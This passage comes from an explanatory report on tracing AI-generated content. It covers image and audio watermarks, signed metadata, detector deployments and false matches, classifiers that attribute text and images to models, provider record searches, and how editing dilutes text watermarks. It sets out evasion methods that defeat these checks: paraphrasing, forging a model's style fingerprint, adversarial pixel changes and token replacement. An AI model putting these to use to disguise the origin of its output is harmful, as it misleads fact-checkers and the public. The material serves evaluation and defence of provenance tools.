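p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If none of 9,999 unmarked pictures scores as high as the disputed one, the p-value is 1 in 10,000. A detector that reports a match only when the p-value is at most 0.001 has a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, as long as the disputed picture resembles the unmarked ones. Repeating the calculation with marked pictures lets the detector return no verdict on borderline scores.

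The mark can also carry a payload, a message that identifies the model or the company that used the encoder. SynthID-O's payload can hold 136 bits. Across the random edits, its decoder read 99.59% of the bits correctly. If the errors were independent, all 136 bits would be right in only about 57% of pictures. Errors probably cluster in badly damaged pictures, which would raise that figure, and a provider can use some of the bits for redundancy. SynthID detects the mark separately from the payload, so it can still detect the mark in a damaged picture when the decoder cannot recover which model the picture came from.

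Changing the pixels of a finished image always lowers its quality somewhat. During development, Google's team compared original and marked pictures side by side, aiming for a mark so faint that they could do little better than guess which was which. For the published comparison, outside raters searched single images for visible flaws, without seeing the originals. They gave 10,000 ratings for each method, on 1,000 generated pictures, and SynthID-O added fewer flaws than any other method tested. Automatic quality measures were a poor substitute for human raters, because two of the other methods scored well on those measures but were rated badly by people. Logos, pixel art and nearly uniform pictures are the hardest to mark invisibly, because they have little texture to hide a signal in. A provider may leave such pictures unmarked, so a missing mark on one is even weaker evidence than usual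 that the provider's model didn't generate it.

*Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) explains that SynthID places its mark for sound in the waveform itself. It marks video frame by frame and treats the soundtrack separately. Google's checking tool can therefore find a mark in the audio between seconds 10 and 20 of a clip but none in the pictures, for instance when someone has put an AI voice over real footage. Audio and video also have a practical advantage over still images because the software can mark one part while the model generates the next.

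### Marking the starting noise

A provider can use a key to choose the noise from which a diffusion model starts. The verifier, who has only the finished picture, estimates that noise by running the generation process backwards, which is called diffusion inversion.

Inversion is easiest to follow for generators that add no fresh noise along the way. At each step of DDIM, a common procedure of this kind, the network estimates the noise ε̂ in the current grid xₜ. The software then computes what the clean picture would be,

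x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ

and mixes it with the estimated noise again, in the proportions for a different noise level s:

xₛ = √aₛ · x̂₀ + √(1 − aₛ) · ε̂

The software generates a picture by setting s slightly below t, so the grid becomes a little cleaner at each step. Setting s slightly above t inverts the process, making the picture a little noisier at each step until the verifier has something close to the starting grid.

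The recovered noise is only approximate. During generation, the network estimated the noise from the noisier of the two grids, but during inversion it has only the cleaner one. The verifier also usually doesn't know the prompt, which influenced every estimate, and edits to the picture add more error. A noise-based mark therefore has to be recognisable in an imperfect copy of the noise.

*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023) marks the grid of random noise from which a diffusion model generates a picture. The method uses the Fourier transform to describe the grid as a sum of waves, writes a pattern of concentric rings over the values for the broadest waves, then converts the grid back and generates the picture. All waves on one ring have the same frequency and differ only in direction, so rotating the picture should move each ring onto itself. The method needs no extra training. Only someone who controls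 the model can detect the mark, because recovering the starting noise from a picture requires the model's weights.

Detection depends on the quality of the inversion. In a reproduction of Tree-Ring, *Invisible Watermarks* (2024) detected 99.6% of unedited watermarked images at a 1% false-positive rate, but did no better than chance on rotated ones, although detection on rotated images had worked well in the original test. The paper attributes the failure to the method needing the recovered noise to closely match the original.

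The rings also alter the noise in the same way every time. *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (2024) averaged many marked pictures and found a faint ripple common to all of them, which an attacker could exploit. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) reports that a detector cannot tell many different ring patterns apart, so Tree-Ring is poorly suited to giving each user or model its own mark.

Gaussian Shading, which Yang, Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the signs of the noise instead of rings. The starting values come from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, which is symmetric around zero, so drawing a value is equivalent to flipping a fair coin for its sign and drawing its size separately. The provider repeats each bit of a message many times, encrypts the result so that it looks random, and uses the encrypted bits in place of the coin flips. A grid of 16,384 values can hold 64 copies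 of a 256-bit message. The verifier inverts the picture, reads the signs, decrypts them and takes a majority vote for each bit. If 70% of the recovered signs are correct, fewer than one message bit in 2,000 is wrong after the vote.

The encrypted bits look like coin flips, so a single marked picture is as good as an unmarked one. But Gowal and colleagues warn that schemes of this type can reduce variety across many pictures. If the provider reuses the same encrypted bits, the numbers in every starting grid have the same signs and differ only in size. Encrypting the bits anew for each picture would solve this, but the verifier would then have to work out which encryption to undo.

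### Pseudorandom codes

*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) watermarks content by changing the random choices behind it. This addresses the problem that a watermark should barely change the content but seems to need a large change to survive editing. A different random starting grid may give a completely different picture, which is fine as long as the model was just as likely to produce it.

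An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some bits have flipped. Ordinary codes have a structure that anyone can spot. In a pseudorandom code, the encoded strings, or codewords, look like random bits to anyone without the key. The provider can draw a new codeword for every picture with the same key.

The key contains a list of hidden parity checks. Each check covers a small number t of positions in the string, and in every codeword the bits at those positions include an even number of ones. Random bits pass each check half the time. The provider flips some bits of each codeword at random before using it, because otherwise an observer who collected enough codewords could find the checks by solving linear equations.

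To test a picture, the verifier recovers the signs of the noise by inversion and counts how many checks they pass. If each bit has flipped with probability e, the share of checks that still hold is

½ + ½ · (1 − 2e)ᵗ

*Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) describes a key generation in which the number of checks is 99% of the number of bits, which would give 16,220 checks for 16,384 noise values. If t = 3 and 30% of the bits are wrong, about 53.2% of the checks hold, or 8,629, compared with 8,110 for random bits. The difference is about eight standard deviations.

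Making each check cover seven positions gives an attacker many more combinations to search, but with 30% of the bits wrong, the expected excess would be only 13 checks, far too few to notice. The claim that nobody can find the mark without the key depends on there being no efficient way to recover the hidden checks, and cryptographers are now examining actual codes for weaknesses.

*An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) used such a code to choose the starting noise of the open model Stable Diffusion 2.1. Under that assumption, the mark is undetectable in the same strong sense as for text. The mark carried 512 bits robustly, and up to 2,500 when nobody tried to remove it. *Reject and Report* (November 2026) extended the idea by placing a digest of the picture's content in the sizes of the noise values, to expose marks that a forger has moved to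 another picture. The method requires the provider to run the generator twice for each image.

### Why Google marks finished images

Noise-based marks can avoid any loss of quality and have stronger mathematical guarantees. Google still chose to mark finished pictures, mainly because that scales better. One encoder can mark the output of every present and future image model, whereas a noise-based mark depends on the model that generated the picture. A verifier who doesn't know which of ten models made an image might have to invert it with each one.

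Detection speed matters too. Gowal and colleagues expect platforms to check images far more often than models generate them, because search engines and social networks may eventually check most of what people share. A 50-step inversion runs the generator's large network 50 times per image, while SynthID's decoder produces a score in a single pass.

Google can also update the decoder, but it cannot change the marks in pictures that people have already downloaded, so a weakness in an old encoder can persist for years. Google keeps its networks private partly because anyone with a copy could search for changes that fool the decoder. People dispute how far a 2026 attempt to reverse-engineer SynthID succeeded.

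### What signed metadata adds

C2PA metadata, unlike either kind of watermark, is a signed statement of how a file was made or edited. The software that makes or edits the file writes the statement and computes a hash, a short digest that changes if someone alters the content. It signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate connects that key to a company.

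A valid signature is strong evidence of who issued the statement, because a forger would need the private key. The statement can also contain much more information than a watermark. The metadata in a sample result from OpenAI's developer documentation gives the issuing company, the model and the time of generation to the second. Cameras can also sign their photographs, as the Pixel 10's camera app does, according to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. An AI watermark cannot identify real photographs in this way, because its absence does not show that a picture is real.

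Metadata is stored separately from the pixels, so a screenshot doesn't copy it. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing and changes of file format among the other ways to lose it. A watermark usually survives a screenshot because it is part of the picture, but detecting it is a statistical judgement that can be wrong. Providers use both because metadata can hold more detail, and the watermark can still provide a simpler signal if the metadata is lost.

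### Deployment

OpenAI began attaching C2PA metadata to its images in 2024. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 19 May 2026) announced that images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API would also carry Google's SynthID watermark. OpenAI extended the watermark to audio on 31 July. It also opened a public page that checks for both signals and reports an inconclusive result if it finds neither.

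OpenAI describes a positive result in two slightly different ways. A help page says that a match means OpenAI's tools generated the image, and that errors are rare. The checking page refers more cautiously to content that the tools "processed".

Google opened its own checker to the general public on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Journalists and researchers had been using an earlier version since May 2025. The free website checks images, video and audio for SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Google said it had marked more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio since 2023, up from 100 billion and 60,000 years in May 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). The total for images and videos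 therefore grew by roughly 570 million a day.

Fact-checkers have used the mark to identify fake pictures. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reported that in the summer of 2026 Snopes exposed a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed after finding a SynthID mark that had survived screenshots on several platforms. In September, Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) traced a fake picture of the British home secretary to OpenAI's tools in the same way.

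The software around a detector can introduce errors. Before the public website opened, most people checked for SynthID by asking Google's chatbot Gemini. Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini tended to repeat its first answer when a user checked two files in one chat. After checking a file without a mark, it reported no mark in a video that had one. The error probably came from how the chatbot handled the result, since the order of the files should not affect the decoder. In January, The Intercept (2026) had received contradictory answers from Gemini about a doctored arrest photo that the White House had posted.

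### The politicians' photographs

On 21 October 2026, two weeks after the public launch, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them said they were not. Full Fact said the images appeared to be real, and Google updated the detector after the investigation.

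The detector may have been right despite the denials. SynthID's encoder works on any finished picture, so a real photograph can acquire the mark when someone uses a Google tool to sharpen it or remove a stray object. A politician may not know that an aide did this, or may not think of it as using AI. In an earlier case, Google told Full Fact that the mark cannot show whether AI created a whole image or only modified an existing one, according to Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*.

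False matches are also plausible. Google says its checks in Search, Gemini and Chrome handle more than a million requests a day. If none of the files were watermarked, the 0.1% false-positive rate in the published tests would produce about 1,000 false matches a day. The rate could be higher for photographs that differ from those Google used to set the threshold.

Google's decision to update the detector makes it somewhat more likely that the detector was wrongly flagging unmarked photographs, which would require a correction to the scoring. But Google would also have a reason to change how it presents results if the watermarks were real and the label made lightly edited photographs look fake. The case therefore does not establish whether the detector made an error or correctly detected minor AI processing.

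Testing the original camera files could show whether the match is real. If the detector flags an original from a camera that uses no Google AI, the match is false. If it flags only the posted version, AI editing is probably the cause, unless recompressing the original produces the same match.

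## Tracing outputs that carry no watermark

Much AI output has no watermark. Anyone can run an open-weight model without one, and most text that Claude wrote before August 2026 predates Anthropic's watermark. A verifier can still compare the output with samples from candidate models, run an image through a candidate model's decoder, or ask a provider to search its records.

### Natural traces in text

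In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well a classifier can tell five chatbot models apart: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They gave all five the same prompts and fine-tuned an existing text model on 10,000 answers from each to predict which chatbot wrote an answer. On another 1,000 answers from each, the classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. This method requires a large sample of each candidate model's outputs, but no watermark key or access to the model's weights.

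Sun and colleagues removed or changed some of the information in the answers, then trained a new classifier on the altered answers to find out which information identifies the model.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with a placeholder for the text | 73.1% |
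| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Paraphrases by another model | 91.4% |
| Translations into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

Word choice alone can identify most answers. Even a simple model that weighs single words and pairs of words reached 85.5% accuracy. GPT-4o favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude often wrote "according to the text" or "based on the text". The results for translations suggest that part of the trace is in the content, since none of the original English words remain. When another language model compared the answers, it described ChatGPT's as detailed and Claude's as more concise.

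Each classifier tested on rewritten text had trained on thousands of texts that the same tool had rewritten in the same way, so the figures do not show that a classifier trained only on original answers would still work after rewriting. Such a classifier could do much worse. A verifier with one disputed essay rarely knows whether someone paraphrased it, or with which tool.

A user can weaken a text watermark by lowering the temperature, but sampling settings seem to change a model's natural traces very little. When Sun and colleagues tried to distinguish answers that one open model, Llama 3.1 8B, had produced with different sampling methods, their best accuracy was 59.6%, against 50% for guessing. The traces also carry over to new topics. For four open models, a classifier trained on answers to one set of prompts identified the source of 96.3% of answers to similar prompts and 92.4% of answers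 to prompts from real users' conversations.

An attacker can study and imitate a model's natural trace because no secret protects it. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite news summaries to resemble the work of another chosen model. Attribution classifiers then attributed 70.2% of the summaries to the chosen model, although the attack had never queried those classifiers. High accuracy on untouched text is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on text that somebody had a motive to disguise.

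### Closed lists and unknown models

The 97.1% figure also depends on the fact that every test answer came from one of the five chatbots. The classifier's five probabilities always add up to 1, so it names one of the five even when the text comes from a sixth model or a human. If a share q of the texts comes from outside the list, and the classifier is right about a share a of the rest, its overall accuracy is

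(1 − q) · a

With a = 97.1% and q = 40%, this comes to 58%. The loss is entirely false attributions, because the classifier has no "none of these" option.

Sun and colleagues tested how a classifier labels texts from a model it wasn't trained on. They added Microsoft's open model Phi-4 to the five chatbots, trained the classifier on five of the six models, and gave it answers from the sixth. When they left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. If a verifier used this classifier on 1,000 texts from ChatGPT and 1,000 from Grok, and it recognised 97% of ChatGPT's, it would attribute 970 + 828 = 1,798 texts to ChatGPT. Only 54% of those attributions would be right.

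Open-world testing includes sources that the classifier never saw in training and measures how often it wrongly attributes their outputs to a model it knows. A developer can reduce this error by adding an "unknown" category or raising the probability needed for a match, but the classifier will then miss more true matches. A classifier can also test only whether one particular model produced the output. This is enough for a provider that wants to recognise its own images, but the classifier must still tell them apart from everything else, including the outputs of models that nobody has released yet.

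Thieu, Zhang and Bai (2026), in *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution*, tested this yes-or-no question with OpenAI's image model DALL·E 3 as the target. They used the neural network CLIP to turn each picture into 768 numbers describing its content and appearance. Their classifier computes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a probability. They trained it on 200 DALL·E 3 images and 67 from each of three other generators.

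They report results as AUROC, the chance that a random image from the target gets a more target-like score than a random image from another source. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Other source | Labelled images in training? | AUROC | AUROC after adding unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wukong | Yes | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Yes | 0.986 | 0.987 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Yes | 0.997 | 0.996 |
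| Midjourney | No | 0.925 | 0.936 |
| Adobe Firefly | No | 0.926 | 0.942 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | No | 0.862 | 0.903 |

The fourth column shows what happened when Thieu and colleagues added "wild" images, a mixture like one that a developer might collect from the internet. They told the classifier to treat all of these as not from DALL·E 3, even though a few were, and minimised

average error on labelled images + λ · average error on wild images

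Calling every image "not DALL·E 3" would make the second term very small. To prevent this, λ was chosen so that the error on labelled images stayed close to twice its original value.

This improved the results for all three generators that had no labelled images, but the wild mixture included unlabelled images from each of them. The gain therefore shows that a classifier can learn from unlabelled examples of a new generator, but not how well it would do on a generator that appeared after the developer collected the mixture.

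AUROC also doesn't directly measure how often a classifier makes false accusations. Thieu and colleagues cite OpenAI's figures for its DALL·E 3 classifier, which wrongly attributed about 5–10% of images from other AI models to DALL·E 3. If 1% of a collection of AI images came from DALL·E 3, a classifier with that error rate would be right in only 9–17% of its matches, even if it found every DALL·E 3 image. That may be good enough for choosing images to investigate further, but a single match would be weak evidence.

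### Reconstruction tests for images

In image generators that work on compressed images, the decoder comes with an encoder, which turns pixels back into a compressed image. (This encoder does not add a watermark, unlike SynthID's.) A verifier can encode a disputed picture, decode the result and measure how much the picture has changed:

error = average of (D(E(x)) − x)² over all pixels

where x is the picture, E the encoder and D the decoder. A decoder can produce only some of the possible arrangements of pixels. If it produced x, it should be able to produce nearly the same picture again. A photograph or another generator's picture is more likely to contain detail that the decoder cannot reproduce, which makes the error larger.

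The test needs the weights of the encoder and decoder but not those of the much larger network that generates the compressed image. The verifier also doesn't have to recover the starting noise through diffusion inversion. Anyone can run the test for an open model, but the provider of a closed model has to run it or share the weights.

A fixed threshold for the error works badly because some pictures are easier to reconstruct than others. Almost any decoder can reproduce a clear blue sky, so a low error may mean that the model generated the picture or only that the picture is simple. Even the right decoder may reproduce a crowded street poorly.

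One remedy is to reconstruct the picture twice and compare the two errors. If the picture came from another source, the first pass changes it a lot because it replaces detail that the decoder cannot produce. The second pass changes it less because it starts from the decoder's own output. A picture that the decoder generated should change by more similar amounts in both passes.

Suppose a simple picture that the model didn't generate has errors of 4 and then 1, while a detailed picture that it did generate has errors of 12 and then 10. Judged by the first error alone, the simple picture looks like the better match. Dividing the first error by the second gives 4 for the simple picture and 1.2 for the detailed one, and the lower ratio correctly identifies the model's picture.

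Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, tested both approaches on seven open generators. LatentTracer searches for the compressed image that best reproduces the picture, then uses the remaining error. Its AUROC was almost 1 for two early Stable Diffusion models but only 0.54 to 0.77 for the other five. AEDR uses the ratio of two errors, corrected for how uniform the picture is. It averaged 0.997 on unedited images and 0.873 after JPEG compression at quality 75, a moderate setting.

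Their own method, SpCon, keeps more information about how the reconstruction changes:

1. The software encodes and decodes the picture x₀ to get x₁, then does the same to x₁ to get x₂.
2. It computes the two changes, r₁ = x₁ − x₀ and r₂ = x₂ − x₁.
3. It splits each change into 16 frequency bands, from broad gradients to fine detail, separately for red, green and blue.
4. For each of the 48 combinations of band and colour, it computes z = log B(r₁) − log B(r₂), where B is the energy of the change, the sum of its squared wave strengths.
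5. It compares the 48 values with those of sample pictures from the target model.

A positive z means that the second change was smaller than the first in that band. Keeping the bands separate helps when an edit affects some frequencies more than others. Suppose the first change has an energy of 8 in a low band and 2 in a high band, and the second has 2 in each. The ratios are 4 and 1, and the ratio of the totals is 10/4 = 2.5. If an edit multiplies the high-band energy of both changes by ten, the totals become 28 and 22, so their ratio drops to 1.27, while the separate ratios stay at 4 and 1. Real edits don't scale both changes by exactly the same factor, so SpCon also learns from the 48 values of compressed, blurred and otherwise edited samples.

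The verifier needs about 100 sample pictures from the target model, and samples from other sources help further. With both, the score is

log p(z | target model) − log p(z | other sources)

where each p is a probability density fitted to the samples. The table compares AEDR with SpCon using three sets of samples. "Outside sources" means photographs from ImageNet and pictures from the generator Kandinsky 3, neither of which appeared in the test. "Tested sources" means other pictures from the same generators and photograph collection that the test used. The last column gives the share of the target's images that each method found on Facebook, Telegram and WeChat, with a threshold that Wang and colleagues had set beforehand for a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

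| Method and samples | AUROC, unedited | AUROC, JPEG quality 75 | AUROC, platforms | Found on platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEDR | 0.997 | 0.873 | 0.903 | 16% |
| SpCon, target only | 0.982 | 0.891 | 0.858 | 9% |
| SpCon, target and outside sources | 0.999 | 0.944 | 0.937 | 40% |
| SpCon, target and tested sources | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.973 | 66% |

The last column matters most to anyone judging a single picture. Despite an AUROC of 0.937, the method missed six in ten of the target's images at a strict threshold after they had passed through a social platform. The 66% in the bottom row was helped by the verifier having samples from every source that could appear. The 40% above it is closer to what a verifier could expect with unfamiliar generators, although the threshold was still set using pictures from the tested sources. False matches on the platforms stayed below 1% in all four cases.

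Combined edits remain difficult. Shrinking a picture to three quarters of its width and height and then compressing it lowered SpCon's AUROC below 0.8, even with samples from the tested sources. Attackers who tried to remove the traces deliberately, using only public information and changing each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255, left the AUROC at about 0.95. Attackers who had the verifier's fitted densities reduced it to 0.31 with changes of a single step, so a verifier should keep those densities private.

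Even a correct match does not prove that the model invented the picture. A real photograph can also match if an editing tool has encoded and decoded the whole image, because the decoder then produces all of its pixels.

### Searching a provider's records

A provider can avoid relying on traces by keeping a copy of everything its model writes. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed searching such records for texts with a similar meaning. The software converts every stored output yᵢ and the disputed text y into lists of numbers, or vectors, that represent their content. It then finds the highest similarity,

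score = maxᵢ (y · yᵢ) / (|y| |yᵢ|)

and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. An exact copy scores 1, and a paraphrase somewhat less. The accuracy doesn't depend on how closely the model's style resembles human writing, so the method should not get weaker merely because models write better.

To test whether a search of stored answers can find paraphrased text, Krishna and colleagues built an 11-billion-parameter model that could reword whole paragraphs and reorder their sentences. With the paraphrasing model at its strongest setting, a search of 3,000 stored answers from the small model GPT-2 XL still found 97.8% of the paraphrases at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 55.8% for a green-list watermark. The search worked best with BM25, a standard formula based on shared words, rather than with vectors designed to capture meaning. Even a heavy paraphrase keeps many names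 and technical terms, which are often enough to find the original.

Larger databases make false matches more likely. If an unrelated text has an independent chance ε of matching each record, its chance of at least one false match among N records is about Nε, as long as that number is small. To keep this at 1% with 15 million records, ε has to be below about 7 in 10 billion. To keep false matches rare as records accumulate, the provider has to raise the threshold, and so misses more paraphrases. When Krishna and colleagues expanded a database from one million to 15 million texts, detection of paraphrases fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for text in the style of old books, and from 90.0% to 80.4% for text in the style of Wikipedia, perhaps because encyclopaedia articles use more standard wording.

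Short texts cause the same problem. Thousands of people and chatbots may have written nearly the same polite refusal of an invitation. The method found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases when it had only 20 tokens to search for, but it worked well with about 50 or more.

Even a perfect search would produce some false attributions, because the records also contain text that a chatbot only proofread, quoted from a published article, or repeated because somebody wanted to plant a record. The prompt and the time of the record usually show who wrote the words first, so a provider that stores only outputs loses important evidence.

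Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that storing ChatGPT's outputs would take 5 terabytes a month, about as much as a portable hard disk holds, so storage was not a serious obstacle. A search at that scale took 130 seconds on a laptop. Privacy is a bigger problem, because the provider has to keep outputs that may include medical questions or unpublished work, possibly after users have deleted their conversations. If the search were public, an outsider could also use it to check a guess about what somebody had asked a chatbot to write. Nobody can search for the outputs of an open-weight model that people run on their own computers, because no central record exists.

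Repeated paraphrasing can defeat the search. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) describes an experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing reduced detection accuracy by 75%. The survey notes that the cause is unclear. The search may have missed a fifth version that kept the original meaning, or the paraphrasing may have changed the meaning, in which case rejecting it was correct.

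### Descendants, copies and second generators

The results of all three methods are harder to interpret when models are related. Developers often fine-tune an open model (train it further on new examples) and release the result under another name. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) found that natural traces in text are generally specific to a model family, and it found some evidence that fine-tuning can change them.

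Further training can change a model's outputs substantially. Sun and colleagues could tell with 96.8% accuracy whether text came from the base version of Qwen2.5 7B or the version trained to follow instructions, about as well as they could separate models from different companies. A text classifier may therefore fail to recognise a model that has been heavily retrained.

Distillation can lead a classifier to attribute outputs to the wrong model family. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They also trained one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on Llama's outputs and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could distinguish the two copies with 98.9% accuracy.

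In these experiments, the style came mostly from the training texts and very little from the model's ancestry. A text that matches ChatGPT's style may therefore come from ChatGPT or from another model trained on ChatGPT's answers. If a provider keeps complete records of its model's outputs and a long, unedited text does not appear in them, the model did not write that text, even if the style matches.

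Reconstruction tests have the opposite weakness, because they can also match images from related models. Wang and colleagues compared three versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 that have identical encoders and decoders. For the Medium and Large versions, SpCon's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.55, at or barely above chance. The Turbo version was somewhat easier to separate from the others, at 0.65 to 0.77. The same difficulty should arise with any fine-tuned or distilled image model that keeps its parent's decoder. A match is then evidence that some model with that decoder generated the image, but not which one, unless the verifier can rule out all but one by other means.

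Identifying a single model within a family from its text usually requires many samples. Liu and colleagues cite a finding by Suzuki and colleagues that even models trained on identical data can develop distinguishable traces, because training involves randomness. These differences can be faint. Sun and colleagues identified which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 had written an answer 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and could tell the 14-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions apart only 63.1% of the time.

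At that rate, a verdict on one essay is barely useful. But if an account has posted 101 texts, all from the same one of these two models, and the errors are independent, the majority verdict would be right more than 99% of the time. An exact match in a provider's records can support attributing a single text to one model, because the record can include the model version as well as the time. A looser match is weaker evidence, since two models often give similar answers to the same question.

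An image that has passed through two generators may have no single source. *Modelship Attribution* (Tan, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) studied this with three face-swapping tools, which replaced the nose, eyes, mouth and eyebrows of a portrait one after another in random order. The study produced 16,740 such sequences. One tool, StyleMapGAN, regenerates the entire image even when the user wants to change only the nose. Its images had very similar frequency patterns regardless of which tools had been used before it, because it had largely overwritten their traces. A classifier that names one source would therefore tend to name the last tool, even if an earlier one had made the change that matters.

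Tan and colleagues instead trained a network to recover the whole sequence of tools from the characteristic way each one alters a face. They trained it on pairs of images from different stages of editing, with only three possible tools. A verifier who finds a picture online usually has neither an earlier version nor a complete list of the tools someone might have used. If the later edit left most of the content unchanged, the image may still match the description stored by the first provider, which could reveal a stage that is no longer detectable in the pixels.

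## How much editing a provenance check survives

People often crop, compress, shorten or reword a model's outputs, and many of them aren't trying to hide the source. Whether a check still works afterwards depends on the edit. The fixed pixel pattern described earlier can still be detected after the picture is cropped to a quarter of its size, but not after it is rotated by a few degrees. Krishna and colleagues' search of stored answers found most heavily paraphrased answers, but few when the text being checked was very short. A robustness figure therefore means little without a list of the edits it covers.

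For text, the easiest set of edits to define is all those that insert, delete or replace at most k tokens. This definition is exact but ignores meaning. Adding "not" changes one token but can reverse a sentence's meaning, whereas a good paraphrase can change most tokens and keep the sense, and translation replaces nearly all of them. Researchers usually define the set of meaning-preserving paraphrases by converting the original and the paraphrase into vectors and requiring a minimum similarity between them. For images, a set might contain all JPEG compression down to some quality, or all crops that keep at least half the picture. Regeneration, in which a second model rewrites the text or redraws the picture, is the hardest to define because the second model may change anything.

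Testers also have to choose between an average and a minimum. If E is the set of edits, x a marked output and τ(x) the edited version, then

average robustness = average over τ in E of Pr[the check finds τ(x)]

worst-case robustness = minimum over τ in E of Pr[the check finds τ(x)]

Suppose a check always finds the mark after nine kinds of edit and never after a tenth. If all ten are equally common, its average robustness is 90%, but its worst-case robustness is zero. The average is useful to a newspaper whose pictures come from people with no reason to disguise them, but an attacker can defeat the check just by discovering the tenth edit.

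### The arithmetic of dilution

A 200-token text with 65% green tokens has a z-score of 4.24, as calculated earlier. Suppose someone replaces half of its tokens, chosen at random, with words picked without the key. Half of the new words will be green by chance. If the green list is the same at every position, each replacement affects only its own score, and the text should now contain

100 × 0.65 + 100 × 0.5 = 115 green tokens

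The expected z is (115 − 100) / 7.07 = 2.12, half of what it was. In general, replacing a share r of the tokens multiplies the expected z by 1 − r.

A longer text can make up for this, but only slowly. If 57.5% of the tokens are green, the expected z of a text of T tokens is 0.15 × √T, which reaches 4.24 at 800 tokens.

The check's success rate after editing also depends on the threshold. Z-scores vary around the expected value with a standard deviation of about 1. A 200-token text with an expected z of 2.12 exceeds a threshold of 4 only about 3% of the time, but it exceeds 2.33, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, about 42% of the time. Tests of the same watermark and edits can therefore give very different robustness results if they use different thresholds.

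Most text watermarks lose more than this because their seeds depend on preceding tokens. If someone changes "a large house" to "a big house" in a text watermarked with the usual green lists, the verifier computes a different list for "house", which is then green only by chance. The replacement therefore spoils the scores of both "big" and "house". SynthID-Text computes its published seeds from the four preceding tokens, so one replacement can spoil five scores.

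If the seed depends on h preceding tokens, a score survives only when its own token and all h tokens before it are unchanged. For random replacements, the share of surviving scores is

(1 − r)^(h + 1)

The table applies this to a text that starts with z = 4.24. SynthID-Text doesn't use green lists, but its scores lose their connection to the key in the same way.

| Tokens replaced | Fixed list | Seed from one preceding token | Seed from four preceding tokens |
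|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.82 | 3.44 | 2.51 |
| 25% | 3.18 | 2.39 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 2.12 | 1.06 | 0.13 |

After half the tokens have changed, getting back to a score of 4.24 takes 800 tokens if the list of favoured words is fixed, and 3,200 if the list is seeded by one preceding token. If it is seeded by four preceding tokens, it takes about 205,000, more than most novels contain. But a fixed list favours the same words in every text, so an observer can learn it by counting words.

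Changing one word also seems to remove several scores in OpenAI's textGrain watermark. OpenAI reports that detection of 200-token passages drops from about 80% to 17% when a quarter of the words change. If the scores follow a normal distribution, these rates correspond to an expected z of about 3.2 before the edits and 1.4 after. If each changed word removed only one score, the expected z after the edits would be 2.4 and the detection rate about 50%. The reported drop is closer to what losing three scores per changed word would produce. This estimate is rough because passages differ in strength and OpenAI's design may not use seeds in this way.

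Real edits often come in clusters, which helps the verifier. If someone rewrites only the second half of the 200-token text, the first half still has about 65 green tokens out of 100. Tested alone, it has a z-score of 3.0, compared with 2.12 for the whole text. But the verifier doesn't know which part is intact, so it has to test many parts. This raises the chance of a false match, so each part has to meet a higher threshold.

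*Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) describes a detector that combines 20 features of a text to make use of the stretches that editing leaves intact. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it found 84% of watermarked texts after one round of paraphrasing, while a detector using a single z-score for the whole text found 42%. After eight rounds, the figures were 64% and 24%, but by then the paraphrasing had severely damaged the texts' quality, so few people would want to use them.

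### A forensic test of three text watermarks

In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, the harshest published assessment of text watermarks, Tamim and Khan (2026) tested whether a detected watermark would be good enough evidence for a US federal court. They used the open-source toolkit MarkLLM to test a green list seeded from the preceding token, a fixed green list called Unigram, and a version of SynthID-Text.

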